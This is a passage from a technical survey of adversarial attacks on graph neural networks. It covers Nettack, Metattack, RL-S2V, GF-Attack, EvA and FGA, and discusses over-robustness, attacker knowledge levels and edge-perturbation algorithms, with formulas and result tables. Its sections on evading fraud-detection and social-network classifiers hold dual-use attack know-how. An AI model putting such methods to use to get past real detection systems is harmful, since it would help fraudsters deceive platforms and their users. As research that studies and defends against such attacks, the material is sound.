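Researchers care about unnoticeable changes largely to ensure that the right answer stays the same. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after faint noise is added, so a model that now predicts "dog" has made a mistake. Edges are different because they are part of the evidence about a node's class. Suppose a paper has two citations, both to work on neural networks. Nettack's budget for this paper is four changes, enough to add four citations to work on theory. Someone who saw only the altered record might reasonably conclude that the paper is about theory.

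On Cora, nobody can say exactly when the evidence starts to favour a different class. Gosch and colleagues therefore generated synthetic graphs from a known random process, the contextual stochastic block model. Each node belongs to one of two equally likely classes. Its 21 features are random numbers centred on one of two points, depending on the class. Any two nodes have a 0.63% chance of being joined by an edge if they are in the same class and a 0.15% chance if they are not. In graphs of 1,000 nodes, a node has on average 3.2 neighbours in its own class and 0.7 in the other, almost the same as in Cora.

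The parameter $K$, the distance between the two centres in standard deviations, controls how informative the features are. At $K = 0.1$ the features are almost useless, and at $K = 5$ they identify the class nearly perfectly without any edges.

Because the recipe is known, so is the best possible classifier, called the Bayes classifier, which picks whichever class is more probable given all the data. If $s$ is the number of neighbours in a node's own class, $o$ is the number in the other class, and the two classes are equally large, then

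$$\ln \frac{P(\text{own class})}{P(\text{other class})} = \varphi + 1.44\,(s - o)$$

where $\varphi$ is the evidence from the features. The constant is $\ln\frac{p(1-q)}{q(1-p)}$, with $p = 0.0063$ and $q = 0.0015$. Adding an edge to the other class and deleting an edge within the node's own class both lower the right-hand side by 1.44. The researchers prove that these are the most efficient ways to change the optimal answer.

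If a node has uninformative features, three neighbours in its own class and one in the other, two false edges to the other class produce a tie and a third changes the predicted class. Informative features increase the number of false edges needed. On average $\varphi$ equals $K^2/2$, so at $K = 2$ the features provide as much evidence as about 1.4 edges.

Gosch and colleagues added 1,000 test nodes, one at a time, to each of ten training graphs for every value of $K$. They then connected each test node to as many nodes of the other class as the budget allowed. The next table gives the share of test nodes whose optimal class changed as a result.

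| Local budget | $K=0.1$ | $K=1$ | $K=2$ | $K=3$ | $K=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 edge | 14.3% | 9.1% | 4.4% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 2 edges | 35.9% | 25.7% | 14.1% | 6.2% | 0.7% |
| 3 edges | 58.5% | 46.8% | 28.8% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
| 4 edges | 76.5% | 66.6% | 47.0% | 25.7% | 3.4% |
| Degree of the node | 75.7% | 55.4% | 39.6% | 21.9% | 3.2% |
| Degree plus 2 | 100% | 99.4% | 80.5% | 51.7% | 9.1% |

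The last row is Nettack's standard budget. At $K = 1$, an attacker with this budget can change the correct answer for nearly every node, while an attacker limited to one edge can do so for fewer than one node in ten.

Cora has no value of $K$, but its edges matter, since Kipf and Welling's network lost 26 points of accuracy without them. The low values of $K$, where edges also matter, are therefore probably the most relevant.

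### Over-robustness

A model can go wrong in two ways once the optimal answer is known. Let $f$ be the model, $g$ the Bayes classifier, $G$ the clean graph and $G'$ the altered one, and suppose that $f$ and $g$ agree about node $v$ on the clean graph. Gosch and colleagues define

$$\text{adversarial example:}\quad g(G')_v = g(G)_v \;\text{ and }\; f(G')_v \neq g(G)_v$$

$$\text{over-robust example:}\quad g(G')_v \neq g(G)_v \;\text{ and }\; f(G')_v = g(G)_v$$

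In an adversarial example, the model changes its prediction even though the right answer stays the same. The opposite error is an over-robust example, where the right answer changes and the model keeps its old prediction. A model that assigns every node to class 0 has no adversarial examples, so it counts as perfectly robust under the usual measure, even though it has many over-robust examples.

To measure over-robustness, the researchers count how many edges they can change at each test node before the model's prediction changes, divide by the node's degree, and average over the test nodes. They then repeat the calculation, but stop counting at each node once its optimal class changes. The difference between the two averages, divided by the first average, is the share of the model's apparent robustness that is over-robustness.

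The table below gives this share at $K = 0.5$, with a budget equal to the node's degree. The "similar" attack links the target to the nodes of the other class whose features most resemble the target's, and the "random" attack links it to random nodes of that class. GR-BCD is a gradient attack on the actual model. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is an ordinary neural network that uses no edges. Label propagation spreads the known labels along the edges and uses no features.

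| Model | Similar | Random | Nettack | GR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 35.6% | 35.0% | 26.4% | not applicable |
| GCN | 30.3% | 29.2% | 11.4% | 7.6% |
| GAT (a GNN that learns how to weight neighbours) | 29.2% | 27.9% | 15.1% | 9.2% |
| Label propagation | 13.7% | 13.4% | 5.4% | not tested |
| GCN with label propagation | 20.9% | 20.0% | 3.6% | 1.9% |

Edge changes never alter the MLP's predictions, so its row approximates the score of a perfect defence. More than a quarter of that defence's robustness would come from keeping predictions that were no longer correct. This share grows with the budget and shrinks as the features become more informative. At $K = 2$, the GCN's share is 14.1% under the similar attack and 0.8% under Nettack.

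Strong attacks produce lower shares because they usually fool the model before the optimal class changes. Weak attacks can badly distort comparisons between models. Under the random attack, label propagation was the least robust method by the usual measure, but at $K = 0.5$ and below it was the most robust once the researchers discounted changes that had altered the optimal class. Under strong attacks, the ranking of the models was much the same with or without this correction.

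Applying Nettack's degree test made almost no difference to the over-robustness measured on a second kind of synthetic graph, one with power-law degrees.

Adding label propagation to a GCN reduced over-robustness without hurting accuracy. At $K = 0.5$, accuracy rose from 71.5% to 86.1%, close to the Bayes classifier's 90.3%. The GCN alone had not been using the known labels of a node's neighbours, which are useful evidence. But these training graphs had far more labels than the usual Cora split, so the gain in accuracy may not carry over to that split.

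Under these definitions, Gosch and colleagues prove that a robust model need not be less accurate when the task is to classify one newly added node. The Bayes classifier has the best possible accuracy and, by definition, no adversarial or over-robust examples. The apparent conflict between robustness and accuracy, which researchers have long debated, comes from requiring predictions to stay the same even after the correct label has changed.

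All of these measurements come from evasion attacks on synthetic graphs with two classes, in the inductive setting. For real graphs the evidence is indirect. On an inductive version of Cora-ML, the researchers linked test papers to similar papers from a single wrong topic until a GCN's prediction changed. For the median paper with one citation, the prediction stayed the same even after they added more than ten false citations. They conjecture that the predictions that were hardest to change are over-robust, but they had no Bayes classifier to check this against.

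### Reading a reported success rate

Experimenters usually count an attack as successful if the model's prediction no longer matches the node's original label. If the false edges have changed the most probable class, a model that correctly predicts the new one still counts as fooled.

Whether that is unfair depends on what the label records. A paper about neural networks keeps its topic whatever it cites, and a fraudulent account is still fraudulent after it befriends honest users. In such cases the original label remains correct, and the misclassification does harm. But the Bayes classifier would make the same mistake, so the problem lies more in untrustworthy data than in the model's design. A defender would need outside information, such as the date of each edge, to do better.

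In other cases the new edges reflect a real change. Gosch and colleagues give the example of an attacker who takes over a genuine social media account and tries to misuse it without being detected. The account's old label is then out of date, and a model helps the attacker if it keeps predicting that label.

Successful attacks are easiest to interpret when the budget is very small. A single false edge changed the optimal class for at most 14.3% of the synthetic nodes, so a much higher success rate with one edge would suggest a weakness in the model. At a budget of degree plus two, a high success rate alone is little evidence of such a weakness.

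Comparing an attack with random false edges partly separates weaknesses in the model from changes in the evidence about a node's class. On the synthetic graphs, every edge to the other class shifts the optimal odds by the same amount, whichever node it leads to. So if carefully chosen edges fool a model much more often than random ones, the extra successes must come from weaknesses in the model. In the experiments of Zügner and colleagues on Cora-ML, a GCN still classified 61% of the targets correctly after random false edges, but only 1% after Nettack. Not all of that gap reflects a weakness in the GCN, because Nettack could also change words and, with seven topics, could point all its false citations at one wrong topic. That is stronger evidence for the wrong topic than the same number of citations spread over six.

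## What the attacker knows about the graph and the model

When Nettack fooled a GCN on almost every target, the attacker knew every paper and citation in the graph and all the training labels. Zügner and colleagues assumed this to test the worst case. Real attackers usually know less, and later researchers have taken away parts of this knowledge to see how much damage an attacker can still do.

### Four kinds of knowledge

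An attacker may know some or all of the following: the graph and its features, the training labels, the model's architecture, and its trained weights or outputs. With the weights, an attacker can compute gradients that estimate how each edge affects a prediction. Outputs reveal less, and how much they reveal depends on the system. Some systems return a probability for every class, so the attacker can see whether a change is moving the prediction in the right direction. Others return only the predicted class, which stays the same until the attack succeeds.

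The usual names correspond roughly to these combinations:

| Setting | Graph and features | Training labels | Architecture | Weights or outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | all | all | known | both |
| Grey-box | all | all | unknown | neither |
| Black-box | all or part | usually none | unknown or partly known | outputs at most |

Papers do not use the names for these levels of access consistently. *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective* (2024) uses "grey-box" for a setting in which the attacker has the graph, the features and the training labels, and a pre-trained classifier estimates the other labels. In *A Restricted Black-box Adversarial Framework Towards Attacking Graph Embedding Models*, Chang, Rong and colleagues (2019) classify Nettack, which has nearly the same access, as "practical white-box".

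"White-box" can also mean much less than full knowledge. *Adversarial Attacks on Locally Private Graph Neural Networks* (2026) uses it for an attacker who can read and change labels but does not know the node features. The paper calls this attacker white-box because the attacker knows the node data, whereas most papers use the term for knowledge of the model.

Definitions of "black-box" differ most among the stricter versions. For Chang and colleagues, a restricted black-box attacker has no labels and no predictions. *Blackknife* (Gao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) calls its attack "strict black-box" because the attacker never uses the model's outputs, yet the attacker knows the true label of every target. In *Navigating the Black Box* (2025), a "strict black-box" attacker knows the true labels of a small group of test nodes that excludes the targets. A reader comparing two black-box attacks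 therefore has to check all four parts.

### Training a stand-in

An attacker who has the data but not the model can train a surrogate model on that data and choose changes that fool it, as Nettack does. The attack then succeeds only if the same changes also fool the target model, which is called transfer. Transfer is plausible because both models learn from the same labels and combine information from neighbours, so a false neighbour is likely to mislead both.

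Nettack chooses its changes using a surrogate model, a GCN without the ReLU, and these changes also fooled models of quite different design. They transfer less impressively when the attacker can change very little. Ngo and colleagues found that Nettack, limited to one change per target, caused misclassification in 27.76% of cases on average across three homophilous datasets and four GNNs. After retraining, the average was 32.48%.

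An attacker who has no labels for training the surrogate may be able to get them from the model. *Dagger* (2026) describes an attacker with access to 5% of a graph. For each node in that part, the attacker submits the visible neighbourhood up to two edges away and receives the predicted class. The attacker then trains the surrogate on these pairs of neighbourhoods and classes. The purpose is to copy the model, but an attacker could also use the copy to plan changes to the graph.

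*GraphIP-Bench* (2026) compares twelve ways of copying a GNN from its outputs. The strong methods that query with real data worked almost as well when the attacker lacked either the features or the edges, but performed much worse without any real input. These results show only that the first step of a surrogate attack is feasible, because a copy that closely agrees with the original model on clean nodes may not fail on the same false edges.

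### Seeing only part of the graph

Zügner and colleagues tested Nettack with part of the Cora citation data hidden. For each target, they gave the attacker a subgraph built by adding the target's neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on until it reached a chosen size. The attacker trained the surrogate on this subgraph alone and chose changes within it. The researchers then copied the changes into the full graph and trained a GCN on the result.

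Direct attacks still did significant damage when the attacker saw only 10% of the graph, although they needed more changes than when the attacker saw all of it. Influencer attacks required the attacker to see about 75% of the graph and make more changes.

The 10% figure is less restrictive than it may seem, because the 281 papers it covers are the ones closest to the target. A two-layer GCN uses features from at most two edges away, so the subgraph probably contained nearly everything that affected the target's clean prediction. The attacker mainly lost distant papers to cite falsely and labels for training the surrogate. The experiment does not cover an attacker who sees a random 10% of the papers, and who would therefore miss most of the target's own citations.

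Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, ran a similar test with a global attack, usually called Metattack, which poisons the edges. The attacker normally knows the whole graph and the training labels but nothing about the model. For the restricted test, the researchers started from the labelled nodes, 10% of the graph, and added randomly chosen neighbours until the subgraph held 30% of the nodes. The attacker planned the changes on that subgraph, and the researchers again transferred them to the full graph before training.

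The table gives the percentage of unlabelled nodes that each model misclassified. CLN (column network) is another GNN. The last column comes from the strongest version of the attack with the whole graph visible and half the budget.

| Graph | Model | No attack | 30% of nodes visible, 10% changes | All nodes visible, 5% changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | GCN | 16.6% | 21.2% | 24.5% |
| Cora-ML | CLN | 17.3% | 20.8% | 20.3% |
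| Citeseer | GCN | 28.5% | 28.7% | 34.6% |
| Citeseer | CLN | 28.3% | 31.4% | 32.2% |

Zügner and Günnemann conclude that the restricted attack consistently increases errors, which holds for three of the four rows. In the fourth, the GCN on Citeseer, the increase of 0.2 points is well within the reported uncertainty, while the better-informed attacker added about six points with half as many changes. The restricted attacker still had a large advantage, because the subgraph included every labelled node.

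### Learning which edge to change

Dai, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, approached the problem from the other side. Their attacker has the graph but varying access to the model, which they divide into three levels:

- In a white-box attack, the attacker can use any information about the model, including gradients.
- In a practical black-box attack, the attacker can query the model about the targets. The model returns either probabilities or only predicted classes.
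- In a restricted black-box attack, the attacker can query the model about some nodes but must then attack other nodes without any queries.

The attack RL-S2V needs only predicted classes from the model. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. The program is given the graph and a target, and changes one edge at a time until it has used its budget. It gets a reward only after the last change, 1 if the model misclassifies the target and −1 if it does not.

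The program learns to estimate the final reward that each choice will lead to. Scoring every possible edge would be slow, since Cora has 3.7 million pairs of nodes, so RL-S2V chooses one end of the edge and then the other. This takes two passes over 2,708 nodes. If $s$ is the current graph with its target, $a$ and $b$ are the chosen ends, and $s'$ is the graph after the change, the two estimates satisfy

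$$Q_1(s,a) = \max_b Q_2(s,a,b), \qquad Q_2(s,a,b) = r + \max_{a'} Q_1(s',a')$$

where $r$ is the reward for the change. After the last change there is no next step, so $Q_2$ is simply the final reward.

Both estimates come from a GNN that computes a score from each node's features and surroundings. It uses the same weights for every target, so RL-S2V can carry out a restricted black-box attack by learning general patterns on nodes it is allowed to query and applying them to nodes it is not.

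For node classification, Dai and colleagues tested a much simpler case than the method allows. The attacker could only delete one edge, which had to be within two steps of the target. The model was a GCN trained on the clean graph and then held fixed. Besides the three citation networks, they used Finance, a graph of one day's transactions at an online retailer, with 2.4 million nodes representing buyers, sellers and credit cards. The GCN had to separate normal transactions from abnormal ones.

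The next table gives the accuracy on targets the attacker could query. GradArgmax follows the gradient. GeneticAlg combines and mutates candidate changes, using the model's probabilities to decide which to keep. Exhaustive search tries every permitted deletion.

| Attack | Information from the model | Citeseer | Cora | PubMed | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 71.6% | 81.0% | 79.9% | 88.7% |
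| Random deletion | none | 67.6% | 78.5% | 79.0% | 87.4% |
| GradArgmax | gradients | 63.0% | 71.3% | 72.4% | 86.3% |
| GeneticAlg | probabilities | 63.7% | 71.2% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| RL-S2V | predicted classes | 62.7% | 71.2% | 72.8% | 85.4% |
| Exhaustive search | predicted classes | 62.5% | 70.7% | 71.8% | 85.2% |

An attacker that saw only predicted classes did about as well as one that used gradients. This is weak evidence for reinforcement learning because exhaustive search did slightly better with the same information. When the attacker may delete only one edge near the target, it can try every option. Exhaustive search becomes impractical when the attacker may delete more edges or also add them, and the node experiments did not test those cases.

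The results on a second set of targets say more about what RL-S2V had learned, because the attacker could not query the model about them:

| Attack | Citeseer | Cora | PubMed | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6% | 80.2% | 80.4% | 91.9% |
| Random deletion | 68.0% | 78.4% | 79.0% | 90.8% |
| RL-S2V | 66.0% | 75.0% | 74.0% | 89.1% |
| Exhaustive search | 62.6% | 70.8% | 71.0% | 88.9% |

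On Cora, RL-S2V lowered accuracy by 5.2 points without querying the model, compared with a maximum of 9.4 points for any single deletion. On Finance, it caused nearly the maximum possible drop, which was only three points.

Accuracy would have fallen to 60% or lower if the attacker had been allowed two changes. Dai and colleagues allowed only one because most nodes have few edges, and removing more than one might change a node's correct label as well as the model's prediction.

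### Attacking without labels or outputs

Chang and colleagues designed GF-Attack for an attacker with neither labels nor model outputs, who therefore cannot train an ordinary surrogate. But part of a GNN's computation does not depend on training. Without ReLU, a GCN multiplies the features by a fixed matrix built from the graph, called a graph filter, and then by learned weights. Anyone who has the graph can compute the filter.

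Let $S = D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2}$, where $A$ now excludes edges from nodes to themselves and $D$ has the degrees on its diagonal. For a GCN with $K$ layers, Chang and colleagues use the filter $(S+I)^K$. Each eigenvector $u_i$ of $S$ is a pattern of values over the nodes, and its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ lies between −1 and 1. Roughly, linked nodes have similar values in patterns with eigenvalues near 1 and opposite values in patterns with eigenvalues near −1.

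The filter multiplies pattern $i$ by $(\lambda_i+1)^K$. With two layers, a pattern with eigenvalue 1 grows by a factor of 4, while one with eigenvalue −0.9 shrinks to a hundredth of its size. This is useful under homophily because the patterns that remain strong are the ones in which linked nodes have similar values.

GF-Attack looks for changes that let more of the suppressed patterns through. With the eigenvalues in descending order, and $\lambda'_i$ for their values after the change, the attacker maximises

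$$\sum_{i=T+1}^{n} (\lambda'_i+1)^{2K} \cdot \sum_{i=T+1}^{n} \lVert u_i^{\top} X \rVert^2$$

In the experiments, the sums covered the 128 smallest eigenvalues. The first factor measures how strongly the filter passes these patterns, and the second measures how much of the features the patterns contain.

The justification is that GNN outputs tend to be well described by a few dominant patterns, so whatever the first $T$ patterns miss counts as damage. The product is only an upper bound on that damage, so raising it does not guarantee more damage. The formula also does not contain the target's class.

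Recomputing the eigenvalues for every candidate edge would be slow, so the attack uses an approximation. For an edge between target $t$ and node $v$, it reduces to

$$\lambda'_i \approx \lambda_i \pm \left( 2 w_{it} w_{iv} - \lambda_i (w_{it}^2 + w_{iv}^2) \right), \qquad w_i = D^{-1/2} u_i$$

with a plus sign for adding the edge and a minus sign for deleting it. The attacker scores the edge between the target and every other node, then changes the highest-scoring ones. The published algorithm updates only the eigenvalues. If the eigenvectors keep their old values, the second factor of the objective is the same for every candidate, and the features have no effect on which edge the attacker picks.

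Chang and colleagues allowed one added or deleted edge per target and held the trained model fixed. The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a two-layer GCN lost. The degree attack picks edges by the number of links that the nodes at their ends have.

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.9 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| Degree | 2.2 | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| RL-S2V | 5.2 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
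| GF-Attack | 7.6 | 7.8 | 8.0 |

GF-Attack was also faster than RL-S2V, taking 13 seconds per node on Citeseer instead of 223. Comparing the damage done by the two attacks may favour GF-Attack, because Dai and colleagues' version of RL-S2V for nodes could only delete edges.

The attacker needs some idea of the architecture, since the filter differs between types of model. The exact number of layers matters less. On Citeseer, every filter order that was tested damaged GCNs with two to five layers, and $K=5$ was usually the most effective. *Adversarial Attack Framework on Graph Embedding Models with Limited Knowledge* (2021) extends the attack and proves that it can work without any assumption about the number of layers.

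A bigger limitation is that existing attacks of this restricted kind rely on homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to share a class. *Restricted Black-Box Attacks on Graphs Beyond Homophily* (Lei, Ding and Wei, 2025) reports that they all fail on heterophilous graphs, where linked nodes tend to belong to different classes, and proposes measuring the distances between nodes instead. An attacker without labels therefore still needs to know, or guess, which kind of graph they are attacking.

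### Searching with predicted classes alone

An attacker who sees only predicted classes cannot tell whether a failed attack on a single target came close to changing the prediction. *A Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attack Against Graph Neural Networks* (Mu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem for models that classify whole graphs, such as molecules, rather than individual nodes.

The problem is easier when the attacker wants to harm many nodes at once, because the number of misclassified nodes rises gradually as the search improves. EvA, a genetic algorithm by Akhondzadeh and colleagues, relies on this gradual change. It starts with random sets of edge changes and measures the model's accuracy under each. It then combines parts of the better sets, replaces some edges at random, and repeats. To compute accuracy, the attacker needs only the model's predicted classes and the true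 classes of the nodes under attack.

Dai and colleagues' earlier genetic algorithm used the model's loss, which depends on its probabilities. Akhondzadeh and colleagues found that accuracy guided their attack, EvA, better than a standard loss, because the loss also increases when already misclassified nodes are pushed further from their true class. They also searched only edges that touch the attacked nodes, and once a node's prediction had changed, they stopped adding edges to it just to change that prediction. On average, EvA lowered accuracy by about 11% more than the best previous attack, even though that attack used gradients.

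These results come from inductive evasion tests, so they do not establish how well the method works on a fixed graph whose owner retrains the model. EvA also has to run the model once for every candidate in every generation, which is easy for a researcher who owns the model but could be impossible for an outsider.

Some attacks need far fewer queries. *Bandits for Structure Perturbation-based Black-box Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (2022) includes edge attacks on node classification that use 50 queries, while a reinforcement-learning attack needed 1.5 to 3 times as many for similar success. More recent query-based attacks in *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* (Liu, Huang and Zuo, 2025) and *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) add new nodes instead of editing existing edges.

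Gao and colleagues attack without querying the model. Their attacker sees only the edges attached to the targets, the targets' true labels, and the features of the targets, their neighbours and some possible new neighbours. The attacker uses this data to train one surrogate for all the targets, then replaces existing edges with new ones so that each target keeps its degree. They report competitive success rates against five kinds of model, but their graphs have several types of nodes and edges, so the result may not hold for a graph like Cora.

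### Which assumptions fit which graph

A citation graph comes closest to the grey-box assumption. Titles, abstracts and reference lists are largely public, as are the subject categories that many archives assign, so an outsider could collect the data, train a surrogate and make a fair guess at the architecture. The changes to the graph are less realistic, because an author can choose the references in a new paper but cannot delete a citation between other people's published papers.

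On a social network, an attacker can see public profiles and the connections around accounts he controls, but rarely the whole graph. Direct attacks are therefore more plausible than influencer attacks that require knowing three quarters of it. The training labels are probably secret, but an attacker who runs fake accounts knows their true class. He therefore sometimes has the labels that Gao and colleagues assume. The platform may also reveal a prediction by suspending an account. Each such query takes time, and the attacker may lose the account.

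In fraud detection, the graph is the hardest thing for an outsider to learn. A fraudster knows his own purchases and cards, but has no reason to know the millions of other nodes in a graph like Finance. An outsider therefore cannot use GF-Attack, which is called a "restricted black-box" attack but needs the complete adjacency matrix. Feedback is easier to get, because the company approves or declines each payment. A fraudster could learn from a handful of these decisions, but could not run the many rounds of trial and error that RL-S2V and EvA need. He also could not delete a stranger's transaction two steps away in the graph. An employee with access to the company's data would face few of these limits.

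## Changing edges to misclassify one chosen node

In a direct attack that changes only edges, every changed edge has the target at one end. In an influencer attack, the attacker leaves the target's own edges unchanged and changes those of other nodes, usually the target's neighbours.

Nettack can do both. Most later methods keep parts of its design and change how the attacker searches for edges.

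### How Nettack chooses an edge

Nettack's surrogate model is a two-layer GCN without the ReLU. Its two weight matrices then multiply each other directly, so a single matrix $W$ can replace them:

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat{A}^2 X W\right)$$

The attacker trains $W$ on the clean graph and holds it fixed. Softmax normalises all of a node's scores by the same amount, which cancels in the difference between two log-probabilities. The attacker can therefore drop softmax and maximise the lead of the best wrong class over the true one:

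$$\mathcal{L}_s(A) = \max_{c \neq c_t} \left[\hat{A}^2 X W\right]_{tc} - \left[\hat{A}^2 X W\right]_{t c_t}$$

The surrogate misclassifies the target $t$ once this value is positive.

The matrix $XW$ has one row per node. For a paper in Cora, the row holds seven numbers, which show how strongly the paper's own words indicate each topic. Changing edges does not change these numbers. It affects the target's scores only through row $t$ of $\hat{A}^2$, which contains the weight of each paper's numbers in those scores.

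Nettack then works greedily:

1. List the edges that the attacker may add or delete. Each must involve a node that the attacker controls, and the change must pass the test on the degree distribution.
2. Compute what $\mathcal{L}_s$ would be after each of these changes.
3. Make the change that gives the highest value.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out.

If the attacker may also change words, Nettack compares the best edge change with the best word change at each step and makes the better of the two.

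A direct attack on a paper in Cora-ML has 2,809 possible edges to evaluate at each step. Eight steps therefore require about 22,000 evaluations, whereas checking every possible set of eight edges would require about $10^{23}$. However, Nettack can miss two changes that work well together if neither scores well alone.

Even 22,000 evaluations would be slow if each one required multiplying $\hat{A}$ by itself again. Zügner and colleagues avoid this by updating the old result. For any node $v$ other than the target,

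$$\left[\hat{A}^2\right]_{tv} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_t \tilde d_v}} \left( \frac{A_{tv}}{\tilde d_t} + \frac{A_{tv}}{\tilde d_v} + \sum_k \frac{A_{tk} A_{kv}}{\tilde d_k} \right)$$

where the sum covers the neighbours that $t$ and $v$ have in common. Flipping the edge between $m$ and $n$ changes only that edge and the degrees of $m$ and $n$. In the sum, only the terms for $k=m$ and $k=n$ can change, so the program replaces those terms and keeps the rest. The number of operations per entry is the same however many neighbours the nodes have.

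In the chain of four papers, $t$–$k$–$w$–$x$, deleting the edge between $w$ and $x$ lowers $\tilde d_w$ from 3 to 2. This raises the weight of $w$ in the scores of $t$ from $\frac{1}{\sqrt{6}}\cdot\frac{1}{3} = 0.14$ to $\frac{1}{\sqrt{4}}\cdot\frac{1}{3} = 0.17$.

Most entries in the row are zero, because only nodes within two edges of the target have any weight. The running time of an edge attack is therefore proportional to the number of changes, the number of attacker nodes, the number of nodes in the graph and the size of the target's two-edge neighbourhood.

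### Why attackers link unlike nodes

A simplified example, made up for illustration and not taken from any of the papers, shows which edges do the most damage. Suppose every paper has a single score, positive for the target's true topic and negative for a wrong one. The model averages the scores of the target and its neighbours. The target has $d$ neighbours, and all $d+1$ papers score +1. If an attacker adds $k$ false neighbours that each score −1, the average becomes

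$$\frac{d+1-k}{d+1+k}$$

With $d = 2$, three false neighbours produce a tie and a fourth makes the average negative. In general the attacker needs $d+2$ false neighbours, which is also Nettack's usual budget, so a target with 20 neighbours requires 22. High-degree nodes are harder to misclassify with a few false edges because each edge has less weight in the average. One false neighbour lowers the average from 1 to 0.5 when $d=2$, but only to 0.91 when $d=20$.

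The example also shows why attackers usually add edges between classes. Adding a neighbour that scores +1 does not change the average, and adding one that scores 0 lowers it from 1 to 0.75 when $d=2$. The best neighbour to add is the node with the strongest score for the wrong class, and under homophily that node usually belongs to that class. Deleting a true neighbour leaves the average at +1, so a greedy attacker sees no immediate gain, although after each deletion the attack needs one fewer false neighbour.

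Influencer attacks are much less efficient than direct attacks. Suppose the model averages twice, as a two-layer GCN does, and each of the target's two neighbours has one other neighbour. An attacker who can add edges only to those two neighbours needs 19 edges to make the target's result negative. A direct attacker still needs only four, if each false neighbour has two other neighbours that score −1.

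Real attackers can do better than the example suggests, because papers differ in how strongly their words favour a topic and the attacker can choose the papers whose words favour one most strongly. On Cora-ML, about three changes to edges and words combined were typically enough for Nettack to make the surrogate misclassify the target node.

In one mixing step, a GCN gives neighbour $v$ of the target $t$ a weight of $1/\sqrt{\tilde d_t \tilde d_v}$, so a false neighbour with few edges counts for more than one with many. If the target had two edges before the attack, a false neighbour that had one edge gets a weight of 0.29, while one that had 99 gets 0.05.

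The second mixing step can cancel this advantage, because a false neighbour brings its own neighbours within two edges of the target. If each of those neighbours has four edges, the low-degree paper and its one neighbour have a combined weight of 0.24 in the target's scores, while the high-degree paper and its 99 neighbours have 0.23. Low degree therefore helps the attacker most when the alternative is a well-connected node whose neighbours have mixed classes.

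### Nettack against retrained models

Zügner and colleagues tested Nettack on five random splits of each graph. In each split, they chose 40 targets from the test nodes that the surrogate classified correctly: the 10 with the largest margins, the 10 with the smallest, and 20 at random. The budget was the target's degree plus two. For influencer attacks, they picked five of the target's neighbours at random as attacker nodes. They retrained every model after the attack.

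The table gives the percentage of targets that each model still classified correctly. DeepWalk learns a list of numbers for each node from random walks along the edges, without using features. An ordinary classifier then predicts the node's class from those numbers. The random attack adds edges to randomly chosen nodes of other classes. FGSM uses the gradient to choose its changes.

| Graph | Model | No attack | Nettack, direct | FGSM, direct | Random, direct | Nettack, influencer |
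|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | GCN | 90% | 1% | 3% | 61% | 67% |
| Cora-ML | CLN | 84% | 17% | 18% | 52% | 68% |
| Cora-ML | DeepWalk | 82% | 2% | 10% | 46% | 59% |
| Citeseer | GCN | 88% | 2% | 7% | 60% | 62% |
| Citeseer | CLN | 76% | 20% | 23% | 52% | 54% |
| Citeseer | DeepWalk | 71% | 1% | 5% | 38% | 48% |
| Polblogs | GCN | 93% | 6% | 41% | 36% | 86% |
| Polblogs | CLN | 92% | 47% | 55% | 56% | 62% |
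| Polblogs | DeepWalk | 63% | 6% | 37% | 30% | 91% |

The DeepWalk results are the best evidence about the effect of changing edges alone. Nettack could also change words when it attacked the other two models, but DeepWalk ignores words, so the attack on it changed only edges. The changes transferred to DeepWalk even though it has no graph convolutions and learns its node embeddings without labels. CLN was harder to fool, especially on Polblogs, where it still classified nearly half of the targets correctly.

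Influencer attacks had a moderate effect on the two citation networks and little effect on the GCN on Polblogs, where the average blog has 27 links. DeepWalk's accuracy on Polblogs rose from 63% to 91% under the influencer attack. An attack should not raise accuracy, so those two figures do not reliably measure DeepWalk's robustness.

The paper also breaks down the results by the target's degree:

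| Degree of target | Correct without attack | Correct after Nettack |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 87.8% | 0.3% |
| 6–10 | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| 11–20 | 100% | 1.4% |
| 21–100 | 100% | 3.6% |
| Over 100 | 100% | 5.0% |

The budget grows with the target's degree, which hides most of the extra difficulty of attacking high-degree nodes and makes them seem only slightly harder to attack. An attacker can make 102 changes when the target has 100 edges, but only four when it has two. Measuring how much degree protects a node requires using the same limit for every target.

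### Scoring edges by gradient

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Gradient Attack on Network Embedding*, set such a limit of 20 changed edges per target. Their attack, FGA, first trains an ordinary GCN, with its ReLU, on the clean graph. It then computes how the target's loss would respond to a small change in each entry of the adjacency matrix:

$$g_{ij} = \frac{\partial L_t}{\partial A_{ij}}, \qquad L_t = -\ln Z_{t c_t}$$

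FGA averages $g_{ij}$ and $g_{ji}$ to get one gradient for each pair of nodes. It ignores impossible changes, such as adding an edge that already exists. From the remaining pairs, it picks the one with the largest absolute gradient, adds an edge if the gradient is positive or deletes the edge if it is negative, and then recomputes the gradients. One gradient computation scores every pair of nodes, whereas Nettack evaluates candidates separately.

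Chen and colleagues attacked 20 random nodes from each class and, in a separate test, the 40 highest-degree nodes. The next table gives the results for a retrained GCN under direct attack. Each failed attack counts as 20 edges in the averages.

| Graph | Targets | FGA success | Nettack success | Average edges, FGA | Average edges, Nettack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | random | 100% | 92.9% | 3.2 | 6.1 |
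| Cora | highest degree | 87.2% | 85.7% | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| Citeseer | random | 100% | 87.5% | 3.9 | 6.9 |
| Citeseer | highest degree | 100% | 97.2% | 5.2 | 7.9 |
| Polblogs | random | 85.7% | 83.0% | 8.8 | 11.9 |
| Polblogs | highest degree | 45.0% | 10.0% | 15.3 | 19.0 |

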